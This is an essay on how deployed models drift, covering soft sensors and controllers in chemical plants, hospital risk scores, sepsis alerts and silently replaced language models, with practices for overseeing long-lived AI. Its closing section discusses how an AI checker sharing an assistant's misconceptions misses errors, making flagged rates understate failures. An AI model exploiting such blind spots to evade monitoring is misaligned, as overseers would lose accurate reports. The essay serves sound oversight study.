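The formula leads to a fixed schedule. An alternative is to refit when a detector raises an alarm, which should avoid needless work while the plant is steady. But detectors can raise false alarms, and *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports that these led to several unnecessary retrainings.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by alarms in 3,933 simulation runs. Each model could be retrained 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in service while its replacement was being prepared. One policy spread the retrainings evenly over time, another retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third retrained when the ADWIN detector raised an alarm. When the model did not change between retrainings, the fixed schedule beat both alarms after abrupt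 and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data. The threshold policy used up most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began, and ADWIN did not detect gradual drift. The alarms did better only when two conditions kept alternating.

When the model also adjusted itself slightly after every example, the retraining policy hardly mattered. In 54 comparisons, no policy beat never retraining by a margin Dasari considered meaningful. This supports combining frequent small updates with occasional refits. However, the model was a linear classifier that received every label immediately. Twenty retrainings in 10,000 examples is also one per 500 labels, which would take more than a year to collect at one laboratory value a day. Soft sensors are refitted on far fewer labels, and in the distillation study by Chen and colleagues, ten refits triggered by a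 statistic worked well.

*From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm rule for neural networks at a 660-megawatt coal-fired power unit in Sahiwal, Pakistan. The networks were trained on January data to estimate the drop in flue-gas pressure across the air preheater, a heat exchanger that collects soot. The rule was to update them when the average daily error exceeded twice the original test error three times in a row, which happened between April 7 and 10.

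Ashraf and colleagues then compared three repairs, using blocks of five or eight days of data. These are the typical errors on the rest of April, compared with an original test error of about 0.038.

| Repair | Five-day blocks | Eight-day blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the last layer only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Adjust all layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Combine several adjusted networks | 0.056 | 0.065 |

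They recommend the combination for five-day blocks, but adjusting the last layer was more accurate in their own results. The best repair for each block size restored roughly the original accuracy. No single repair was best for both block sizes, and one month of data from one plant is too little to choose between the repairs.

The cause of the failure is also uncertain. The January data had one record every ten minutes and the April data one every eight, so the data collection changed along with the plant. The team ran the comparison on stored data after the event, so it doesn't show how an update would have gone in service. Tuning and training the original networks took 15 to 19 minutes, which gives an idea of the computing time involved.

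### What Japanese plants reported in 2009

The best-known figures on who updates models, and what they find difficult, are old. They come from a 2009 Japanese survey, reported by Kano and Ogawa, of 439 soft sensors and 305 model predictive controllers.

The most common complaint about soft sensors was loss of accuracy because the process had changed, which made up 29% of the answers. The burden of collecting data came second at 22%, and the burden of modelling third at 14%. Another 7% of the answers were about loss of accuracy after a change in operating conditions, which is closer to covariate shift. Together, the two kinds of drift made up over a third of the answers.

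Passing on engineering know-how was the main problem in maintaining controllers, with 44% of answers, ahead of responding to declining performance, with 33%. Many skilled operators were close to retirement at the time, and there were too few control engineers. Vendors had supplied 94% of the controllers, so many plants depended on software they hadn't written.

Self-tuning control, in which a controller changes its own settings as the process changes, was almost unused, with 17 of 19 answers reporting no use at all. Kano and Ogawa explain that engineers and operators felt a "vague distrust" of it as a black box. It was also no better than simpler methods that people could understand, such as switching between fixed settings according to operating conditions.

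Later papers still rely on this survey. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015) cite the 33% figure in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, and Kano (2023) uses the survey in *Evolution and Challenges of Virtual Sensing Technology* to explain what became of neural-network soft sensors. A more recent survey by Lawrence and colleagues reviewed published research and did not question plants. The 2009 percentages are therefore best treated as historical, although later accounts also report a shortage of expertise.

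### Who looks after the models

Forbes and colleagues, including engineers from Honeywell and the oil company Saudi Aramco, report that responsibility for monitoring controllers is often vague. Saudi Aramco has more than 100 model predictive controllers at 20 sites. Engineers at each site check the controllers frequently, while a small central group of experienced specialists oversees technical reviews and reports to management.

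| Level | What it checks | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Share of time in use, state of the underlying control loops | Daily to weekly |
| Engineering | Quality of the controller models and soft sensors | Monthly to quarterly |
| Management | Use across the company, financial benefit | Every three to six months |

Problems that persist at one level go up to the next. *Keeping Advanced Process Control (APC) Performance and Maintenance and Improvement*, by Ooyama, Onodera and colleagues, describes daily maintenance at Mitsubishi Chemical and work there on detecting deterioration sooner.

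Plants can fall back on simpler control because predictive controllers normally run on top of ordinary feedback loops, each of which typically holds one quantity at its target. Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant had 5,006 of these loops and 56 model predictive controllers. If operators switch a predictive controller off, the loops beneath it keep running, though usually with wider safety margins. The loops also need maintenance. In one large Mitsubishi plant, engineers retuned 112 of 190 loops in 12 days, which reduced the average fluctuation of the controlled quantities by 37%.

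A controller's design also affects how easily engineers can maintain it. Forbes and colleagues describe the advantages of splitting one large controller into several small ones. Operators can switch off one that fails and leave the rest running, and engineers have fewer models to check. The drawback is that no single controller then optimises the whole unit. Forbes and colleagues also note that many engineers prefer simple models with only a gain, a delay and a response time, because staff without specialist training can judge whether those values are plausible.

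Engineers need good records for later decisions because they compare each new model with the previous one and must know why the two differ. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking maintenance records to see which instruments were reliable, and the control logic to see whether a stored "measurement" is actually a calculated value. Safety law may also require a formal review of some changes. Records also help in judging the controller's financial benefit, since after a few years the plant has often changed too much for a meaningful comparison with its performance before the controller.

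### When maintenance lapses

The trade magazine Control Global, citing earlier publications, reports that about 65% of advanced control projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second or third year. Performance typically declines slightly at first and then substantially, as it would under a squared loss. An industry article on the news site Zawya puts the loss from controller downtime at up to 35% of the total benefit over five years. It describes plants that postponed maintenance until the next shutdown and let performance decline in the meantime. The article promotes software meant to prevent such losses, so its figure may be high.

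Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that plants commonly either shut controllers off or narrow their limits so far that they achieve little. A controller with narrowed limits still counts as "in use", so a review that records only the share of time in use would miss the problem. In a discussion among refiners published by AFPM, a US industry association, one speaker said a plant should first measure whether the controller is on, then whether it is moving the valves as intended, and eventually how much money it earns. The speaker suggested reporting those earnings every month, along with the benefit the plant missed.

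Drift is only one reason controllers fall out of use. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes vendors who tune a system and leave. Within months, operators may return to old habits or switch the system off after wrongly blaming it for an incident. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* adds that faulty instruments can force a plant to turn off part or all of a system. Emerson's *Embedded APC tools reduce costs of technology* lists other causes, including expensive retesting, missing maintenance budgets and untrained operators.

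Operators may also switch off a controller that is working correctly. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine in which two steam supplies control two moisture readings. When one supply reaches its limit, the controller lets the first reading fall below target so that the second can come closer to its own. This looks like a mistake to someone used to separate loops. At Saudi Aramco, controllers are used clearly more where operators have had basic training and talk regularly with the engineers. The 65% figure therefore can't measure how fast models drift, because it also reflects poor training and lost trust.

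Soft sensors have a similar history. Many Japanese companies introduced neural-network soft sensors in the 1990s, but Kano reports that most had disappeared from plants by the time of the 2009 survey. One reason was that plants run in a narrow range to make good products, and a linear model is accurate enough there. Another was the burden of rebuilding the neural-network sensors. Pantelides, Pereira and colleagues report in *Process Operations* that much complex plant software also proved hard to maintain after a successful launch.

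### Should plants let models update themselves?

The main argument for automatic updating is the shortage of engineers. Forbes and colleagues write that people skilled in both the process and control theory are becoming rare, and that those who set up a controller have often moved on by the time it needs a refit. Software can now do much of the work. In a Saudi Aramco refinery, a program moved seven controller inputs in small steps while the controller kept running. The test took about four days, much less time than the original test, and the engineers began building models after the first day.

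Under the formula, cutting the cost of a refit from $10,000 to $1,250 halves the best interval to 21 days and reduces the total daily cost from $356 to $89. Part of the cost of a refit comes from waiting for data, and better methods can also shorten that wait. Kano describes a project in which engineers rebuilt a soft sensor for printer toner quality after a change of equipment. By transferring knowledge from the old equipment's data, they cut the time needed from 40 days to 10.

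Kano reports that automatic systems called just-in-time soft sensors ran for a long time in a petrochemical plant without maintenance, and that several were still in service in 2023. He adds that the method doesn't suit every plant. Many plants still don't use soft sensors' estimates for control because of doubts about their reliability.

The main argument against automatic updating is that a bad update is hard to spot. For example, a model that has forgotten too much looks accurate until conditions change. Forbes and colleagues found that software sometimes estimates delays wrongly from data collected while the controller is running. They also found that engineers still relied largely on their own judgement to choose which stretches of test data to use, because the automatic tools were immature. They write that "the engineer in the loop is there for a reason". An engineer who doesn't know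 what changed in the process can't support the new model when it performs badly. Siang and colleagues note that plant staff need to be able to explain a model before they will trust it.

The dispute depends largely on how often automatic updates go wrong and what each failure costs. Suppose an automatic refit costs $500, and 2% of such refits do $100,000 of damage before anyone notices. The expected cost is then $2,500 per refit, a quarter of the $10,000 for a refit by hand. The two methods would cost the same if the failure rate were about 9.5%, or if it stayed at 2% and each failure cost $475,000. Neither Kano nor Forbes and colleagues give a failure rate, and in a plant with explosive materials a single failure could cost far more than these figures.

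The benefit of automatic updating also depends on how fast the process changes. Forbes and colleagues argue that most chemical processes change too slowly for their controllers to need to adapt quickly and automatically. In a plant as steady as the drier that Bakirov and colleagues tested, automatic updating would add risk for almost no gain in accuracy.

Vendors of commercial control software have settled on a compromise in which the software runs the tests, estimates the models and grades them, and the engineer decides which to install. Engineer Live's *Adaptive process control delivers greater profit* presents this as a selling point of AspenTech's product. At least one vendor lets engineers set limits on the model's parameters in advance, so that the software can't propose a physically impossible model.

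Engineers are more willing to automate changes to soft sensors than to controller models. Forbes and colleagues, who want to keep an engineer in charge of controller models, say that automatic modelling and adaptation of soft sensors would be very valuable. Many plants already automate the bias update, which operators can easily check because it changes only one number.

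## How learned systems outside industry lose accuracy in use

Hospitals, airlines and software companies also keep models in service long after fitting them. These models are affected by changes in how staff work, new diseases and replacement software rather than by ageing reactors. Hospitals offer the most detailed evidence because they usually find out what happened to each patient.

### Hospital risk models

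A hospital risk model uses a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event, such as a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Researchers judge such a model partly on discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random patient who had the event received a higher score than a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also judge calibration, which is how closely the scores match the actual rates of the event. Of 100 patients with a score of 20%, about 20 should have it. A model can lose calibration without losing discrimination, since halving every score, for instance, leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

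To test calibration, researchers fit a line on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b falls to 0.7 while a stays at 0, the predictions are too extreme. A predicted risk of 5% then corresponds to an actual risk of 11%, and a predicted risk of 90% to an actual risk of 82%.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation put them into routine use. Nobody changed the models or their alarm thresholds in that time. Each cell below gives the values before use, in the first six months, and after that.

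| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope b | Outcome known after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients getting worse on a ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 1–4 weeks |

In the ward and sepsis models, b fell by 0.13 in the first six months while the AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The model based on scans had the largest fall in AUROC and the smallest in b.

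The decline in b was associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory values, but had almost no association with changes in patient demographics. These gaps and delays resemble the instrument dropouts discussed earlier. If staff record things later or less often, a missing value indicates a different risk than before, so P(y|x) changes even if the illnesses don't. Kopanitsa had at most two years of monthly values per model to separate several causes, so the ranking of causes is less certain than the decline itself.

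Lost calibration matters most when a hospital adds up many predictions. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used data from 589,310 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimated each patient's probability of admission from the first assessment on arrival, and the sum of these probabilities forecast the number of beds needed. They trained the model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023.

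| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Error in beds per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.875 | 0.047 | 7.4 |
| Retrain every six months | 0.893 | 0.026 | 4.0 |
| Retrain every three months | 0.892 | 0.028 | 4.5 |

The frozen model's AUROC was higher than the 0.860 it had scored on the 2016–2017 data, but its bed forecast was inaccurate. Errors about individual patients largely cancel when summed, but a bias they share accumulates. With about 208 visits a day, an average bias of 3.6 percentage points per patient puts the forecast off by 7.4 beds, or about 12% of daily admissions. Retraining twice a year worked as well as retraining quarterly. The bed error still grew over the six years under both schedules, possibly because each refit kept all the earlier data and so gave recent changes little weight.

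A small repair is sometimes enough to correct a model that has drifted. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 study of intensive care units in Silesia, Poland, distinguishes level drift, in which a moves and b stays near 1, from structural drift, in which the inputs' weights change. Of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death, 15 differed significantly between the earlier and later parts of 2010–2020. These changes partly cancelled out, so the fitted model kept its ranking and its slope, and only a moved. Re-estimating that one number corrects such a model, much as a bias update corrects a soft sensor after a shift in y.

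A model of severe tooth loss in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) also drifted mainly in the overall level of its predictions. Researchers fitted it to a 2016 US health survey and applied it to later ones. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it was predicting about 27% more cases than occurred.

Other hospital models have stayed accurate for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) describes ten models that researchers in Hong Kong trained to predict patient deaths. Each was trained on one year's admissions from 2008 to 2017, and all were tested on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on 2008 data and 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data, and the model trained on 2013 data did slightly better than both. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, however. *Longitudinal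 Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports both AUROC and calibration for models that predict kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. The AUROCs were stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make the models less useful for clinical decisions.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven types of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. In all seven, ranking stayed stable but calibration worsened. Random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions did.

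In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025), a model of drug-resistant infections had an AUROC of 0.92 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data and 0.59 on cases from 2024. The share of fully resistant infections had dropped from 76% to 38%, but this label shift alone can't explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on P(x|y), which pure label shift leaves unchanged. Something else must also have changed, unless the model had overfitted its small data set. The 2024 test had only 60 cases, so the 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.47 to 0.70.

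### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

A well-known case of sudden drift in hospitals involved a model from the records company Epic, which many US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021).

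| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many low-risk patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share of patients who did would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 more alerts a day, so the hospitals also had more patients whom the model scored as high-risk. This is a change in P(x). Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether P(y|x) changed too.

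The relation between COVID-19 sepsis and death clearly changed. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) examined 431,017 admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals. Between spring 2020 and late 2022, the death rate from sepsis caused by COVID-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while the rate from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model that had learned the first wave's death rate would have predicted more than twice the later risk, and retraining once in mid-2020 would have built in that error.

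### Warnings that change the outcome

A hospital model can also cause the drift that makes it look inaccurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the low blood pressure, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and more effective treatment makes this apparent error larger.

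Retraining can make matters worse. Suppose 40% of patients with certain readings go into shock if untreated, treatment lowers this to 10%, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

| Model version | Training data | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Patients who go into shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated patients | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | Patients under version 1 | 10% | No | 40% |
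| 3 | Patients under version 2 | 40% | Yes | 10% |

In the second training set these patients look low-risk only because the first version had protected them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that arises when people act on that model. Retraining then means

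θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) for Z drawn from D(θₜ)

where Z is a case with its inputs and outcome. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the loss's gradient depends on the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The 20% threshold breaks the condition, because a tiny change in a score near 20% switches the treatment on or off. In a similar toy case of theirs, retraining also alternates for ever.

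With repeated retraining, the predictions settle on a stable value if doctors respond to them gradually. Suppose a predicted risk of p leads to an actual risk of 0.40 − 0.75p. If the first version predicts 40%, the next versions predict 10%, 32.5%, 15.6% and 28.3%, and the predictions converge on 22.9%, which matches the actual rate. That final model is perfectly calibrated, but 22.9% of patients go into shock, compared with 10% under the first version, which overestimated the risk by 30 points. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the smallest loss on the data that its own use produces. With squared error, it would predict 31% here, and 17% of patients would go into shock. Neither definition includes the number of patients harmed.

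Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the underlying question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it.

Most evidence that retraining can cause harm comes from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes one based on 130,000 critical care admissions. In it, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining on data that its own use had shaped. When a hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury and then built one to predict deaths, the second lost 8% to 15%.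 Part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could have the same cause, since staff acted on the ward and sepsis scores. But the outcome that the ward model predicted remained about as common, at 8.7% to 9.1%, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Acting on a prediction can make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a rule that denies a scarce form of life support to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. One group has a predicted survival of 9%, so its members don't get the treatment, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%.

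van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the AUROC can rise while this happens. In their example, a cancer centre that used to treat everyone now reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who would have benefited. They die sooner, the gap between the groups widens, and the model separates them better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed the outcomes, and so was of no use for their decisions.

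Plant control hides drift in a similar way, as when operators raise the temperature to make up for a weakening catalyst. Treatment in a hospital acts like that temperature change, and a model fitted to readings and outcomes without accounting for treatment learns the wrong relation. The main practical difference is that plants record the controller's actions, while *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record what doctors did in response to a score.

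Engineers can also change the temperature on purpose to recover the true relation. A hospital could similarly keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors receive no score. This is ethically difficult because, in the example above, withholding the score would cause 30 additional cases of shock for every 100 patients with the dangerous readings. The problem of doctors acting on scores already affects national systems. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) describes the fourth version of Scotland's emergency admission score, whose developers had to deal with the fact that family doctors could already see the third version's scores and act on them.

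### Thirty-two data sets from four industries

The most widely cited figure for how often models decay, 91%, comes from a 2022 study of small models on tabular data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 data sets and four kinds of model: ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. They picked only data without abrupt changes and models with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9 at the start. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and tested it dT days later, using the ratio

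E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They saw degradation in 91% of the combinations.

The 91% is the share of combinations that degraded, whether slightly or severely. The sample is narrow, with 15 data sets on flight delays at different US airports, 11 on share prices, and six on waiting times at four clinics and the weather in Basel. Some models kept nearly the same error for several years, including one for patient waiting times whose data drifted downwards. On one weather data set, a neural network was accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout.

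A frozen model's expected error is the average of a fixed loss over P(x, y), so it can't change unless P(x, y) does. Vela and colleagues conclude that model ageing is separate from data drift, which is true in the sense that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. But one cause they describe, instability in the model, can reduce accuracy only if the data also change, even if the change is too small to see in a plot. The straight line fitted to a parabola lost accuracy in this way when its inputs moved.

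They also found recurring contexts. Errors in predicting flight delays and clinic waits rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, although the raw data showed no seasonal pattern. For the Basel weather, a neural network trained on three months of data had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year. One would expect the same of a soft sensor trained without data on summer cooling water.

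### Language models and silent replacement

A language model's weights store facts from training data collected up to a certain date. When an election changes who holds an office, the correct answer to a question about it changes, and so does P(y|x). New names and events in people's questions change P(x). Web search helps by making the current fact an input, just as measuring catalyst activity helps a soft sensor by making that activity an input. The model then has to read an unfamiliar page correctly instead of recalling the answer.

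A provider may also replace the model behind an unchanged name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when prompted to. GPT-3.5 became much better at the task. These models are now several generations old, but users can see similar unexpected changes whenever a provider serves successive versions under one name.

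This case falls outside the usual scheme because only the model changed. A prime number stays prime, so P(x) and P(y|x) were unchanged. The equivalent in a plant would be a vendor replacing a soft sensor overnight without telling the operators. However, a company that feeds the language model's answers into a second model does face drift, because the second model's inputs now relate differently to the truth. The same happens in a plant when an input sensor is recalibrated.

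Users can detect that a model has been replaced by asking the same questions repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) records ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks monthly and daily, because comparing a few fixed versions can miss changes in between. Asking each version the same 50 questions with known answers would expose a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%, which is nearly four standard errors. Detecting a two-point fall at two standard errors would take about 2,700 questions in each test. Fixed questions can't show whether the model's knowledge is out of date, though, unless someone keeps the answers current.

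### How these cases compare with plants

The table sorts the cases by the scheme used for plant causes.

| Case | P(x) | P(y\|x) | Does the old condition return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and sepsis models, unchanged for up to two years | Inputs missing or late more often | Changes | Not during the study |
| Emergency admissions in Perth | Changes, above all in the recorded complaints | Changes | Not by 2023 |
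| Sepsis alerts in spring 2020 | Changes within three weeks | Not measured | Only partly, since COVID-19 remained |
| Deaths from COVID-19 sepsis | Varies with each wave | Death rate falls by half | No |
| Successful warnings | Stays, unless treatment alters the readings | Changes through the model's use | Yes, if the warnings stop |
| Flight delays and clinic waits | Little visible change | Changes with an unseen yearly cycle | Yes, every year |
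| A language model's knowledge | New topics | Changes when facts change | Rarely |
| A replaced language model | Stays | Stays | Only if the provider restores the old version |

Drift caused by a model's successful warnings has no close match among the causes of drift in industrial plants. A cleaned heat exchanger fouls again because of the oil, whereas the old relation between the model's inputs and the outcome returns because someone retrained the model or switched it off.

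| Setting | Main sources of change | Speed | When the truth is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Fouling, catalyst decay, feedstock | Usually weeks to years, but sudden at cleaning | After hours or a day |
| Hospital | Record-keeping, treatment, new diseases | Months, but three weeks in 2020 | After one day to eight weeks |
| Flights and share prices | Seasons, demand, markets | Months | Within hours or a day |
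| Language model's knowledge | Events in the world | Continuous | When someone checks the answer |
| Language model's version | The provider | Immediate | At once, for questions with known answers |

Hospitals wait longer than plants to learn the true outcomes of their predictions, but they learn many more of them. The ward model in Kopanitsa's study made 1.24 million predictions in at most two years, or at least 1,700 a day, while a typical soft sensor gets one laboratory value a day. Many of the ward predictions concern the same patients, so they provide less information than the same number of independent predictions would, but they still allow a hospital to refit slopes that a plant could not.

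A plant can still use the conversion formula at temperatures it has not tried, as long as only the catalyst's activity has changed. No comparable formula links a nurse's notes to sepsis, or a model's training cut-off to the answers that have gone out of date, so hospitals and software companies have to take new measurements wherever conditions have changed.

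## What plant practice implies for overseeing long-lived AI systems

Plant engineers have kept ageing models in service for decades, mostly by routine. They expect a model to decay and set aside money for its upkeep. They compare its output with laboratory values, limit how far an update can move it, and review changes before they take effect. They also run the emergency shutdown system separately, so it still works when the model is wrong. Hospitals, employers and software companies that keep AI systems for years could adopt all five habits, but some depend on things only a plant has.

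### Expecting decay and budgeting for it

Plants that stop paying for a model's upkeep often end up switching it off, so well-run plants schedule the work. US law sets some of the deadlines for reviewing the plant itself. *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), aims to prevent releases of dangerous chemicals and covers, for example, any process with at least 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are up to date, audit their compliance at least every three years, and revise their hazard analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process. These deadlines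 apply even if nothing seems wrong.

This habit transfers well to AI systems because it requires only money and a regular schedule. A hospital that checked calibration every quarter would probably have caught the falling slopes in the ward and sepsis models within their first year.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, has a similar requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools and some medical devices. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must monitor them after sale under a written plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Providers therefore have considerable freedom to choose what they measure, and a plan that tracked only how a model ranks patients could miss a loss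 of calibration.

Budgeting is harder outside plants because nobody knows the decay rate in advance. A refinery can expect severe fouling in six to eighteen months, while hospital models have drifted over two years in some cases and within three weeks in others. An organisation that doesn't know its decay rate can still decide how long it would tolerate an unnoticed failure and check at least that often.

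### Checking against an independent measurement

A laboratory sample is a useful check on a soft sensor because the laboratory doesn't rely on the sensor's inputs or formula, so the two are rarely wrong at the same time. Similar independent checks exist for only some of the output of a general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or coding assistant. Programmers can run tests on the code it writes, and a calculator can check its arithmetic. But no instrument measures whether a summary left out the most important point or whether advice was good for the person who received it.

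The nearest substitute is for qualified people to review a random sample of answers. Suppose reviewers check 200 answers a month at five minutes each, which takes about 17 hours. If 5% of answers are normally wrong, 17 or more errors would be a reasonable alarm level. It would give a false alarm in about one month in forty and would catch a doubling of the error rate, to 10%, in about four months in five. Smaller changes need many more reviews. The sample has to be random because complaints cover only the errors that users notice. During the pandemic, nurses could report that there were too many sepsis alerts, but they had no similar way to notice a missing one.

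Companies can also have a second AI system do the checking, which is cheaper but less independent. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and the checking system catches 90% of errors of every kind. It then flags 9% of answers and misses errors in 1%. If the two systems learned from similar data and share the misconception behind half of the errors, the checker catches none of that half, so it flags 4.5% of answers and misses errors in 5.5%. The assistant is still wrong 10% of the time, but anyone who saw only the number of flagged answers would conclude that its error rate had halved.

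Plants also record what they tested. Under the US rule, each inspection record must include the date, the inspector's name, the equipment's serial number and the result. For an AI system, the model version takes the place of the serial number. If the record omits the version, a reviewer can't tell whether a rise in errors came from a change in users' questions or from a new model under the same name.

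### Limiting how far an update can move a model

Engineers can easily set limits for a soft sensor. In the catalyst example, where operators hold the conversion at 0.80, they could cap the bias correction at 0.05 in either direction. The correction reaches this cap when the catalyst's activity has fallen to about 0.85. An engineer then has to decide whether to refit the model, replace the catalyst or raise the cap. Without the cap, the correction would keep growing without anyone having to make that decision.

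The US rule similarly requires employers to write down safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure. According to a non-binding appendix, operators may adjust the process freely within these limits, but going outside them requires a formal review. If the reactor's upper limit were 360 °C, operators who raised the temperature to make up for the decaying catalyst would reach that limit soon after the catalyst's activity fell below 0.8.

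Engineers have to measure the total change from the version they last approved. If a rule limited each daily update to 0.005 but did not cap the total, the correction could still reach 0.10 in 20 days, even though each update looked harmless.

A large neural network has no single number to cap. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use computing power as a measure of change. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a "new" model if it uses about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Below that threshold, the guidelines don't specify who must ensure that the modified model complies with the law. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because a bias update takes almost no computing and shifts every output.

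Limits on behaviour are closer to what plants do. A company can ask the old and new versions the same questions and reject the update if too many answers get worse. This test covers common behaviour better than rare behaviour. If 3,000 test conversations show no serious failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a service with a million daily conversations would have 1,000 serious failures a day.

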